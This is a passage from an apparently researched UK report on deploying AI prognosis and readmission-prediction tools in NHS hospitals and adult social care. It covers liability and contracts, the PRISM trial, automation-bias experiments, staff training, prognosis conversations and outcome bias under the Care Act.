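The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI, as with any other aid. Medical Protection points out that, under the GMC's record-keeping standards, a doctor who uses transcription software must make sure the notes are accurate and leave out nothing relevant. A doctor who let an invented reason into the record would break the same standards. Nurses answer to the Nursing and Midwifery Council, whose code also requires accurate records.

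It would be fair to ask the nurse who crossed the man off why she ignored a fever, but much less fair to blame her for missing an error in a note she never saw or in a model she could not check. NHS England's *Artificial intelligence guidance for health and care professionals* advises staff who doubt an AI result to raise their concerns within their organisation, but a nurse can only do that if the result looks doubtful.

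### Shared responsibility and what contracts should say

The National Commission proposes a shared-responsibility model, in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. According to HTN, it wants contracts between manufacturers and providers to set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments that each side takes on for deployment and use. This is meant to prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without the support to do the job. Bone (2026) reports in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* that professionals also need to know their own responsibilities.

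A contract for the readmission tool in that spirit might divide the work like this.

| Subject | The supplier's part | The trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| New versions | Give notice and send test results | Repeat the local test before switching |
| Faults | Tell every customer within a fixed time | Report harmful errors and keep the logs |
| Known weaknesses | State which patients the tool serves badly | Give those patients another route to a call |
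| Staff time | Say how long a proper check takes | Give nurses that time, or make fewer flags |
| Claims | Carry insurance and pay for harm from its own defects | Pay for harm from use outside the intended purpose |

NHS guidance on note-taking tools, which Pulse quoted, says that NHS organisations may still be liable for claims, that clear contracts can reduce their financial exposure, and that the subject "remains complex and largely uncharted". A small start-up may be unable to pay claims it has agreed to cover, so a trust buying from one should ask to see its insurance policy.

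The contract is a limited remedy because neither the nurse nor the patient is a party to it, and a small trust may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. If the trust built the tool itself, it has nobody to share the responsibility with, so the board has to make sure that the trust carries out the duties in both columns.

Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame when AI goes wrong, and agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. But it was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law. Medical Protection has an interest in moving claims from doctors to software companies, but it has a point, because a contract can settle which company pays in the end without making it easier for the patient to claim against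 the maker. The Commission did ask DHSC to bring together health organisations from across the UK to make sure that patients have access to redress. The government has accepted this and the other recommendations, but that doesn't yet give anyone a new right.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) was more positive. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said that managing AI's safety "is not the responsibility of any one organisation". She particularly welcomed the proposal that the MHRA guide manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people use equipment. Human factors matter to the hazard log because two of the three entries above depend on what a busy nurse notices on a screen. HSSIB has also begun an investigation into note-taking tools in hospitals. These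 tools can invent text, as can any prognosis tool that generates explanations, so the findings should be useful here too.

### What the public asked for

Individuals submitted about two-thirds of the 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence. Among respondents, 73% thought the current rules were insufficient on safety, 71% on transparency, 65% on monitoring after sale, 61% on clinical evidence and 61% on data privacy.

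Respondents disagreed about what is wrong with the rules. In the MHRA's (2026) summary, 77% of patients and members of the public called them too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called them restrictive. More healthcare professionals thought the rules too loose (52%) than restrictive (37%), while more healthcare providers thought them restrictive (48%) than too loose (38%). On data privacy, 82% of public respondents thought the rules insufficient, compared with 37% of industry respondents.

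About half of professionals and providers, and 75% of patients and the public, said that existing liability laws are unfit for AI. Most industry respondents (62%) said the laws work in most cases but leave gaps. Only 14% of them thought the law sufficient, so even the companies don't fully share the taskforce's confidence. When the MHRA asked who should be liable after a bad outcome, some respondents chose the professional, the hospital or the manufacturer, and many wanted liability split according to what each party controlled.

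The Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos also held workshops in which 78 members of the public discussed the subject at length. That is far too few people to estimate percentages for the whole public, but such workshops can show what people think once they have had time to consider a subject. In the foreword to the call for evidence, Denniston and Hughes, who led the Commission, wrote that views became more nuanced when people worked through real examples and trade-offs.

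A UK government summary of all the research, including the public deliberation, found that support for AI was conditional. People were fairly relaxed about administrative uses and much more cautious about anything that affects diagnosis, treatment or access to care. A readmission flag falls between the two. A hospital might describe it as a way of sorting phone calls, but a patient who didn't get a call may well see it as a decision about access to care.

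### Telling patients

No law in England specifically requires staff to tell each patient that AI has played a part in their care. Several general duties cover some of the ground:

- Data protection law requires the trust to explain in a privacy notice what it does with patients' records. If software alone makes a significant decision about a patient, the trust must tell them about it.
- Before treatment, a doctor must explain the risks and alternatives that would matter to a reasonable patient. If a predicted risk of death is the reason for advising against chemotherapy, it is hard to see how the doctor could leave it out.
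- Under the duty of candour, a trust must tell the patient or family when an incident in its care has caused serious harm. If a false low score contributed to the man's death, an honest account would have to include it.

A privacy notice on a website may satisfy the first duty even if few patients read it. According to the MHRA, the Commission proposed a proportionate approach to keeping patients informed when AI is used. This may reflect the call for evidence, in which patients wanted clarity about AI's role in their care and professionals worried about having to explain every tool to everyone. The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) promises clearer information for patients and stronger opportunities to raise concerns, but none of this is yet a legal duty.

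Site A could add a few lines to every discharge leaflet saying that software reads the discharge note to help nurses choose whom to phone, that a nurse makes the choice, and which number to ring if the patient feels worse or has questions about the software. Every discharged patient should get the leaflet. Nurses can explain the tool when they phone the 1,775 patients it flags, but the other 8,225 won't get a call on its advice, and they include the 150 it wrongly fails to flag.

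## Putting predictions into clinical work and training staff

A prediction helps a patient only if somebody can act on it. At Site A, that means a phone call a day or two after discharge. The nurse asks about symptoms, checks that the patient has the right tablets and arranges whatever is missing. The trust should decide what the nurse can arrange before it designs the screen. If the district nurses have no visits left that week, the call will only uncover a problem that nobody is free to deal with.

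### From the score to the phone call

Once the doctor has signed the discharge note, the nurse who makes the calls should see the scores in the record system she already uses. General practices in south Wales had to use a separate website for PRISM, a tool that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission, so staff typically printed a list or copied it into a spreadsheet. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, interviewed GPs and managers at 18 of the practices. One GP had 53 patients on the list and had to work out largely by hand why each was there. A few practices added a pop-up to high-risk patients' records, so that receptionists knew to offer them an early appointment.

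Each entry on Site A's list should show the predicted risk, when it was calculated and the sentences from the notes that support it. The risk should be a number. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 American cancer doctors three invented patients with lung cancer and asked how long each would live. Seeing a predicted life expectancy in months raised the share of accurate answers by 27 percentage points. Reading only that the patient had a good or poor prognosis compared with the doctor's other patients raised it by 2 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers had centred the predictions on the same benchmark they used to mark the answers, so some gain was almost guaranteed. The result still suggests that doctors use a number more readily than a ranking.

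The nurse then rings the patient or records that she didn't because the patient already has a home visit, the return is planned, or she disagrees with the score. She also needs a button to add patients the tool left out. Each reason should take one click, because a busy nurse will skip a form. Thirty days later, the data staff can compare her decisions with what happened. At Site A, about 40 in every 200 flagged patients come back. If nurses took 200 flagged patients off the list and only 10 came back, their judgement was adding something, whereas 40 would mean they did no better than removing names at random.

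### Matching the threshold to the hours

At 20 minutes each, calls to the 1,775 patients flagged in Site A's test take about 592 hours a year. That is 11 hours a week, or nearly a third of a full-time nurse's time, not including unanswered calls, holiday cover or the visits that the calls lead to. Around 475 of the 592 hours go to people who would not have come back.

Suppose the trust can pay for only 300 hours, which is enough for 900 calls. The analysts sort last year's patients by predicted risk, count down to the 900th and use that person's risk, say 14%, as the new threshold. The same records show what the change costs in missed cases. (As before, the figures are invented.)

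| Nurse hours a year | Calls | Readmissions flagged | Readmissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 450 | 170 | 330 |
| 300 | 900 | 250 | 250 |
| 592 | 1,775 | 350 | 150 |
| 900 | 2,700 | 400 | 100 |

Cutting the call budget from 592 hours to 300 misses another 100 people who are later readmitted. Doctors judged 44% of the unplanned readmissions in the NYUTron study preventable. If the same share applies here, the cut misses up to 44 preventable readmissions, or one for every seven hours saved. Calls will not prevent them all. If they prevented a quarter of the 44, each readmission prevented would take about 27 hours of calls, which is probably still cheaper than an emergency admission. Raising the budget from 592 hours to 900 gives a worse return, because it finds only 50 more people who are readmitted.

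A trust can also fix the share of patients it flags. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial in which software scores patients every week and flags those above the level that marked the top 7.5% in the training data. A fixed share helps managers plan staffing, but it isn't based on whether the flagged patients would benefit. Flagging the top five patients each day has a similar fault, because the nurse can end up ringing low-risk patients on a quiet Sunday and leaving out someone with a 25% risk on a busy Friday.

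### What happened when Welsh practices used PRISM

All of this assumes that the calls work, but the largest British test of a similar idea found no sign that it reduced admissions. The test was of PRISM, which uses 37 facts from GP and hospital records and local deprivation data to estimate a patient's chance of an emergency admission in the next year. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues tested it in 2013 and 2014 at 32 practices with 230,099 patients (*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, 2018). Every practice started without the tool, and groups of practices received it in random order until all had it (a *stepped wedge* design). Each practice got two hours of training and could call on two local GPs for advice. During the trial, the Welsh government also paid practices to review the 0.5% of patients at highest risk.

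Once practices had PRISM, emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department visits by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. NHS costs rose by £76 per patient per year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106), although introducing the tool cost 11p per patient. Deaths did not change. Patients reported slightly better physical health and slightly lower satisfaction.

PRISM ranked patients reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.749, so poor prediction probably doesn't explain the extra admissions. Snooks and colleagues suspect that the tool alerted GPs to unmet needs and made them more willing to send people to hospital. One GP told Evans and colleagues that the practice had invited patients in to write care plans, and "we ended up admitting them because we'd seen them and they looked unwell". Some of those admissions may have been good care. The extra community teams meant to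 support the practices never arrived, so GPs had few alternatives to hospital.

The size of the £76 increase in costs is harder to explain. Practices logged in to PRISM only eight times each on average, and most used it on fewer than 0.5% of their patients. The increase was statistically significant only in the two lowest risk groups, which held 95% of patients and which GPs had little reason to review. The analysis adjusted for season and trend, but something else may have changed during the trial. The trial is good evidence that PRISM did not cut admissions, but weaker evidence that it caused the whole increase.

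Use of risk prediction tools continued regardless. NHS England committed £480 million to a similar scheme between 2014 and 2017, but the planned national evaluation never took place. *Improving event prediction using general practitioner clinical judgement* cites a survey that found 39 such tools in UK primary care. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025) still describe the tools' effects as poorly understood in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, and have planned a second study.

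### Later trials

A Swedish trial had a better result, probably because dispatchers already had to choose which patient to send an ambulance to first. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied moments when more low-priority patients needed an ambulance than there were ambulances free. In a random half of these, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of cases with the marker and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have sent it to the sickest patient in 55.7% of cases.

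The trial required no new staff or services, because dispatchers would have sent the ambulance to one of the patients anyway. But the gain was borderline statistically significant, and the trial measured which patient the dispatcher chose, not whether more patients survived.

In cancer care, more accurate predictions can fail to benefit patients. The doctors in Parikh's experiment estimated survival better after seeing the predictions, but they recommended palliative care or a talk about future care only about one percentage point more often than before. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, nearly all American, of prompts that remind clinicians to discuss future care. In the randomised trials, prompts roughly doubled the odds that a talk was documented. Referrals to palliative care rose in only five of the 19 studies that counted them,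 and length of stay did not change in any of the five that measured it. Prompts worked better when combined with training or record templates than alone.

Entries in the record are also a weak measure of what patients gain. *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* reports a trial with 141 patients in which nurse-led talks led to more entries but did not significantly increase patients' own engagement in planning. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care* did find three trials with better results than usual care, including fewer readmissions in one, but it also found that studies of accurate models rarely linked them to any change in care.

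Sometimes a model's prediction doesn't change the clinician's forecast. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* describes a randomised study in which anaesthesia staff reviewed records during surgery and predicted death and kidney injury, with or without a model's predictions. According to *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, the model did not help because clinicians stuck to their own estimates.

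### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a wrong output because a computer produced it. The opposite error is to ignore a correct one. Recent experiments with language models have measured both errors, mostly with diagnoses, which researchers can score immediately.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 study in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. Half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output.

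Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often the same doctors rejected a model's correct advice and how often they accepted its wrong advice. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answers with sources and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and the model was wrong.

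Doctors were much less likely to keep their own right answer when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, but they matter for Site A's safety case, which replaces invented reasons with sentences copied from the notes. A genuine sentence beside a wrong score could make doctors less likely to doubt the score.

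Experience only partly protects staff from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with breast X-rays, which did not use a language model. Wrong suggestions cut correct readings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The trust staff report is also a poor guide to whether they will accept a wrong recommendation. The participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

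Experts seem more likely to ignore correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors looking for abnormal tissue in the gullet disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and that experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust them.

Real clinics may differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's report and found no systematic difference, which suggests the doctors were not simply copying it. The comparison can't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

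Warnings about a model's reliability can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave half of 72 doctors the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on the views of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The Swedish dispatchers also had a coloured marker, which showed the model's own confidence, but they followed high-confidence advice barely more often than low-confidence advice (81.7% against 80.3%), although the high-confidence advice was right more often (78.5% against 67.4%). A trust should therefore test whether its warning changes what its own staff do.

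Another remedy is to have the doctor write down an estimate before seeing the score. Patients seem to like this. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, their dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor judged first. The drawback, shown in the anaesthesia study, is that people who commit to a number may then ignore a better one. That risk seems worth taking with a tool that predicts death, because a wrong score could lead a doctor to give up on a patient too early. If the tool only lists patients for a nurse to phone, writing down an estimate first probably isn't worth the nurse's time.

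### Does a human in the loop make the tool safe?

The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) reports that the National Commission found that the public's conditions for supporting AI in healthcare include human oversight. The experiments suggest that people overseeing a model catch some of its errors and miss many. In Chanda's study, doctors who had already reached the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when the model was wrong.

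Staff can also get worse results from a good tool by overruling it. Spangler and colleagues estimated that dispatchers would have sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 72.2% of cases if they had always followed the model, compared with the 68.3% they achieved when free to overrule it. Trusts also cannot rely on staff to learn a tool's faults by using it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated fictional patients whom an AI system had wrongly sorted into two groups by how well a drug would work. The drug's effect did not differ between the groups, but the doctors struggled to learn this from the results.

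At Site A, the bigger gap is that nurses check only flagged patients. About one in 55 unflagged patients will return to hospital, so a nurse reading their records at random would rarely find one who will. She would find more by reading the records of unflagged patients going to care homes, at least one in 17 of whom will return.

Human checks work best when the person has information the model lacks and time to use it. A nurse on the phone can hear whether a patient is breathless, so a false flag takes 20 minutes of her time and does little harm. A doctor looking at a 70% risk of death within a year has no similar way to check it. The trust should not list "a doctor reviews the score" as a control for wrong scores of this kind unless it has measured how often its doctors notice them.

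### Training by role

The doctors in Pakistan were still misled by planted errors after twenty hours of general training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Attending a course is therefore weak evidence of competence, and it is better to watch staff do the task.

| Role | What they must be able to do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| User, such as the nurse making calls | Explain what a 20% risk means, notice a score that doesn't fit the patient and overrule it | Practice cases with wrong scores among the right ones, counting both kinds of error |
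| Clinical lead | Choose the threshold and say what it costs in missed cases | Cut the nurse hours on paper and ask for a new threshold |
| Clinical safety officer | Judge whether each control works, and stop the tool | Stage a fault and time how long it takes to switch off the scores and tell the wards |
| Data staff | Spot missing notes, and reproduce the tool's results | Remove one ward's notes from a test file without telling them |
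| Board member | Ask what follows a flag, whom the tool misses and who can stop it | Ask the member to defend or oppose continued use from the latest report |

The practice cases need to include enough wrong scores. Someone who accepts a third of wrong scores would still reject all three in a short test about 30% of the time, but would reject all ten in a 30-case test less than 2% of the time. Staff also need time to check scores during the working day. Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 nurses and managers in China for *Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and found that verifying output and fitting it to the patient were part of the job, with added workload among the risks.

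Health Education England, now part of NHS England, published two reports with the NHS AI Lab in 2022 on clinicians' confidence in AI. Their goal was appropriate confidence, where staff trust a tool as much as the evidence and the case in front of them justify. A course that only makes staff more enthusiastic about AI does not meet that goal. The second report grouped staff by whether they set policy or commission, build, deploy or use tools, which is similar to the grouping in the table.

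General AI training includes online introductions and a fellowship, started in 2022, in which clinicians work part-time on real AI projects. The Royal College of Radiologists has promised to support doctors' training in AI. None of this teaches a nurse how a particular tool behaves on her ward, so the trust has to provide that training itself.

There appears to be no published figure for how many NHS staff have been trained on a language-model prognosis tool, which is unsurprising because none is in routine use. A trust can report what share of the people with access to the scores have passed the practice cases.

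### Talking about prognosis

A predicted risk describes a group of similar people. A doctor might say, "Of 100 people in your situation, about 30 will die within a year and 70 will not, and I can't tell which group you will be in." This wording is clearer than "a 30% risk" and harder to mistake for a definite prediction about the patient.

Survival times need more care. For one patient in Parikh's experiment, the prediction was 18 to 24 months, around a benchmark of 21. The researchers used ranges because specialists advise against giving a single figure. But this range is far too narrow for one person. If half of similar patients die within 21 months and deaths occur at a steady rate, only about one in ten will die between months 18 and 24. A quarter will die within nine months, and a quarter will live beyond three and a half years. Staff should give this wider range to a patient who is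 deciding whether to wait for a grandchild's wedding.

Some patients don't want a figure for their prognosis. In *'It's given us the opportunity'*, McGlinchey, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied a programme at two NHS hospitals for people with advanced cancer or kidney failure. Doctors asked themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 12 months. If they would not, they offered the patient a conversation at the next appointment and an information sheet to read beforehand. The patient could refuse. The programme planned 30 minutes for each conversation, twice the usual slot. Doctors had a day's training and a written guide, and they recorded the conversation where other staff could find it.

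The 14 patients whom McGlinchey and colleagues interviewed found the conversations valuable. Some described a new sense of direction, though others were still afraid. All were white British and had agreed to the conversation, so the findings may not hold for people who would have refused or who come from other backgrounds. The doctors found it hard to fit the conversations into ordinary clinics. A prognosis tool could help doctors choose whom to invite, alongside their own judgement, but it would not shorten the conversations.

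Cancer staff in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* thought that a six-month prediction would make these talks easier to start, but worried that poor communication would distress patients. The Welsh GPs mostly did not tell patients their scores, for fear of alarming them into going to hospital. Withholding a score is easier to defend when it is used to list patients for routine review than when it changes their treatment.

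Keeping a score from a patient is also harder now that many patients in England can read their GP record, including hospital letters, in the NHS App. A man who has told his doctor that he doesn't want to know his prognosis could open a letter and find a 60% risk of death. The software should keep the number out of letters unless a doctor chooses to include it, and the record should show what the patient has asked to be told.

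A high predicted risk of death is a good reason to offer a conversation about care near the end of life, but not enough to justify withholding treatment. Intensive care might lower one patient's risk from 60% to 40% and do nothing for another whose risk is 30%. Doctors who withhold treatment because of a prediction can also make it come true. If patients with a predicted risk above 90% never go to intensive care, nearly all of them will die, and the tool will look accurate even if treatment could have saved some of them.

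Decisions about resuscitation need particular caution. A doctor in England must normally involve the patient before recording that staff should not attempt resuscitation, and must consult the family if the patient can't take part. The recorded reasons should be about the patient's illness and wishes, and the doctor should be able to defend them without the tool's score.

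## Using prognosis tools in adult social care

The 81-year-old woman with pneumonia may leave hospital unable to wash or dress without help. That help is social care. Her council, rather than the hospital, assesses what she needs and what she can afford to pay, and a private company will probably provide the care. No published British study appears to have tested a language-model prognosis tool in this setting. The two most useful recent studies applied older methods to council records, and the same problems would affect a language model.

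### Who pays and who provides

Between July 2024 and June 2025, England's 152 councils assessed 599,000 people who had received no long-term council support in the previous year, according to *Adult social care in England, monthly statistics* (2025). Li and Hussein (2026), in *Understanding the adult social care market in England*, report that fewer than half of requests for state-funded care result in any public funding. In 2022–23, 37% of care home residents and 23% of people using community care paid for themselves. Just under 15,000 care homes and almost 15,000 home care agencies provide the care. The number of agencies has nearly doubled in a decade, mainly because new single-location businesses have opened.

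Money affects where people live as well as what care they get. The means test ignores the value of a person's home if they receive care there, but usually counts it if they move into a care home. A widow who owns her house therefore has a financial reason to stay in it that a tenant with the same illness does not. A downstairs bathroom or a daughter who can stay overnight may also delay the move by years. Health records contain little information about people's finances, housing or family support.

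Providers have financial interests too. *England's two tier care system deepens social care inequalities* (2024) cites an official finding that homes charge self-funders up to 41% more than council-funded residents in the same building. According to the Office for National Statistics, self-funders make up 50.9% of residents in homes rated outstanding and 24.0% in those rated inadequate. A model that predicts hospital admissions from care homes may therefore partly predict how much money each home has. A home could also use predicted decline to turn away people who will cost more to look after. A council that pays for such a tool should forbid this in the contract.

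### The Oxfordshire study

*Anticipating health and care trajectories from routinely collected social care records* (Gu, Nourse and colleagues, 2026) used Oxfordshire County Council's records from 1993 to 2024, which covered 27,590 adults with a median age of 74. The researchers estimated that the records included around 90% of people receiving care in the area, and so presumably left out many who arranged their own.

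The researchers predicted whether a person would start a new long-term care plan, be admitted to hospital or die, each within one, two and three years. People in social care have no single starting date, such as a hospital discharge, from which to count. The researchers therefore made predictions at six-month intervals in each record, using only what the council knew by then, and checked what happened next. One person could have many predictions, and there were 389,148 for death alone.

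The main model is XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting rather than a language model, which did better overall than logistic regression and a random forest. The researchers used a small medical language model, BiomedBERT, only to turn the text in the "other condition" box into numbers. They reduced these to ten, which are among the 198 inputs.

| Outcome | How the record defined it | AUROC across the three periods |
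|---|---|---|
| Death | Recorded year of death | 0.874 to 0.893 |
| Hospital admission | An admission in the council's own record | 0.795 to 0.821 |
| New care plan | A new long-term plan that did not overlap an earlier one | 0.738 to 0.749 |

The predicted risks were well calibrated overall but slightly off at the highest risks. Among the fifth of people with the highest predicted risk of a care plan, about 55% started one within three years, against 31% of the rest. For hospital admission, the figures were 44% and 13%. Age influenced the predictions most. People with long-standing care plans were less likely to die, which the researchers attribute to stable circumstances rather than to protection from the plan.

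These are respectable results from data that councils already hold, but a council could not put the model to work on them:

- The records come from one council, and the researchers tested the model on other people in the same records rather than on a later year or another area.
- They had no link to NHS data and could not tell how many hospital admissions the council's record missed.
- The record did not cover isolation, housing quality, money or help from family.
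- A year of death is a crude date for judging a 12-month prediction.
- The researchers set aside people who died before a care plan or admission instead of counting them as not having one. This tends to make the predicted risk too high for frail people, some of whom will die first.
- They did not report accuracy by ethnicity or deprivation, and say that future tests should.

### Predicting a move into a care home

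Clarkson, Lerigo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of prediction models for predicting social care strengths*, followed 20,218 people aged 60 or over in Manchester's records for up to two years. Of these, 713 (4%) moved permanently into a care home, which may be the outcome families ask about most. A logistic regression predicted the move with an AUROC of 0.80.

That figure probably overstates the model's performance. Of the 713, 177 already had "residential care" recorded as their accommodation, and predicting a care home for them is easy. Private renters moved into a care home at the same rate as owner-occupiers, 1.7%, although the abstract names private renting as a strong predictor. The table behind that claim gives private renting a standard error of zero, which is impossible with nine cases. A social worker who saw "private tenant" listed as a reason for a high score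 would be misled.

The study excluded people under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, the legal checks on care that confines someone who cannot consent to it, because they could not agree to the council's privacy notice. Many of them are among the people most likely to enter a care home. Clarkson and colleagues have put a prototype calculator online but advise councils not to use it for individual decisions until others have tested it elsewhere.

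Earlier models have a more basic fault, in that it is often unclear what they predict. *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults*, a review of nine models, found that only two studies reported whether the admissions they counted were permanent. The others may have counted a two-week respite stay the same as a permanent move.

### What the records hold

| Record | Who is in it | What it lacks |
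|---|---|---|
| Council case record | People who have asked the council for help | Daily notes, and most care that people buy themselves |
| Care provider's record | Everyone the home or agency looks after, including self-funders | The council's assessments and most medical history |
| GP and hospital records | Nearly everyone | Much of what happens at home |

The provider's record would suit a language model best. A daily note such as "Refused lunch again, took two of us to get her up" contains two signs of decline that the council will not see until its next review. Neither the Oxfordshire nor the Manchester study had such notes.

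In March 2026, 83.7% of provider locations had a digital social care record, covering 92.0% of people receiving care, according to *Adult social care provider statistics, England* (2026). A year earlier the figures were 76.8% and 85.7%. These figures come from providers' own reports and do not measure the quality of the notes.

Malley, Westwood and colleagues (2026), in *A rapid evaluation of the implementation of Digital Social Care Records*, interviewed people at 30 care providers. Digital records saved time where providers introduced them well, but some providers had chosen the wrong system and some had given up. Staff needed to be able to work offline because internet access was patchy. Workers with limited English or poor eyesight found the records hard to use, so a short note may reflect the writer's difficulty with the system rather than an uneventful day. Some systems let staff tap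 icons or emojis, which leaves less text for a language model to use.

Progress in joining these records is slow. Since July 2023 councils have had to send NHS England *client level data*, a standard set of facts about each person. The data cover assessments and care that councils arrange, so most self-funders are missing. Clarkson and colleagues found that the data still include many of the most useful predictors, and researchers should eventually be able to use the data. Manchester's council can already see some local NHS data under the city's devolution arrangements. In December 2025 the trade body TSA (2025) welcomed a government update on the next steps towards national data infrastructure for social care. The planned single patient record may help later. For now, a council that wants all three kinds of record will usually have to negotiate for each.

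### When past care stands in for need

Suppose a council wants to know which older people will need a large home care package within a year. Its records show who received one, so the developers train the tool to predict that. In the north of the area, agencies have plenty of staff. In the south they can't recruit, and the council has been offering people less. An occupational therapist who visited 100 people in each half would find that 40 need a large package. (The figures are invented, and everyone who received a package needed it.)

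| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| Need a large package | 40 | 40 |
| Received one | 36 | 18 |
| Average risk the tool predicts | 36% | 18% |
| Need one, but count as "no" in the training data | 4 | 22 |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, because 36 people in the north and 18 in the south did receive large packages, and it would pass a silent trial. The council then uses the scores to share out next year's 54 large packages, and 36 go to the north and 18 to the south. Sharing them by need would give 27 to each half, so nine people in the south lose out to nine in the north whose need is no greater. The new records again show 36 and 18, so retraining the tool on them repeats the pattern, even if the southern agencies have found staff by then.

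Deleting the postcode would not solve this problem, because past hours of care and the name of the agency carry much of the same information. Past service use was among the stronger signals in Oxfordshire. Clarkson and colleagues left it out of their model because it is a response to need and so an outcome in itself. But the outcome they used, moving into a care home, has the same weakness. In Manchester, 1.1% of Asian people moved into a care home, against 4.5% of white British and Irish people. The records cannot show whether families preferred to manage at home or the available care homes didn't suit them.

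Gu and colleagues go too far in suggesting that their care-plan prediction be read as a risk of future service need, although they accept that eligibility rules and local capacity affect who gets a plan. Someone whom the council turned down, or who paid privately, appears in the data without a plan, so this reading would treat them as having had no need. Van Kessel and colleagues point out that even representative data can carry past bias if nobody examines how the developers defined the outcome.

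One way to test an outcome is to ask whether it would change if the council's budget doubled and everybody's health stayed the same.

| Outcome to predict | Effect of a bigger budget | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a care package | Large | Forecasting next year's spending if policy stays the same |
| Moves permanently into a care home | Considerable | Planning care home places |
| Has a fall or an emergency admission | Some, since good care prevents a few | Choosing whom to visit first |
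| Can no longer wash, dress or use the toilet without help | Small | Estimating need |

The last outcome is the best label for need, but councils record it patchily. Manchester, for example, had data on difficulty with eating for only 24% of its cohort, because staff measured it only if a first contact led to a full assessment. A council could pay occupational therapists to assess a random sample of 300 people, including some it turned down and some who pay for their own care. At 90 minutes each, the assessments would take 450 hours, or about 12 weeks of one person's time. The analysts could then check whether people with the same assessed need get the same predicted risk in both halves of the area. In the example, they would find predicted risks of 36% and 18% where both should be 40%.

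### The Care Act

The Care Act 2014 governs adult social care in England, and the other UK nations have their own laws. Under the Act, a council must assess any adult who appears to need care, whatever it thinks about their level of need or finances. A low score from a prognosis tool is therefore not a reason to refuse an assessment. The council must also involve the person and consider what they want from daily life, which a model trained on past care packages cannot supply.

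When deciding whether somebody is eligible for care, the council must ignore help that the family already gives. A tool trained on past care packages tends to underestimate the needs of people whose families help them. If a daughter washes and dresses her mother every morning, the council may never have needed to send anyone, so the tool learns to predict that people like the mother need little care. The daughter has her own right to an assessment as a carer.

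The Act also gives councils a good reason to want a prognosis tool, because it requires them to help prevent or delay the need for care. Offering a bathroom rail to someone at high risk of a fall fits that duty well.

### Capacity and best interests

A tool might estimate that a woman with dementia has a 60% risk of moving into a care home within two years, and her son might want her to move now when she wants to stay at home. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, staff must assume that she can make this decision unless they establish that she can't. Before deciding that she can't, they must give her practical help to make it. The score doesn't measure her capacity, and making a choice that others think unwise doesn't prove that she lacks it.

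The score might still be relevant information, since she is legally expected to weigh the likely consequences of each option. A social worker could tell her that about six in ten people in similar circumstances moved within two years, and ask what would make staying at home work.

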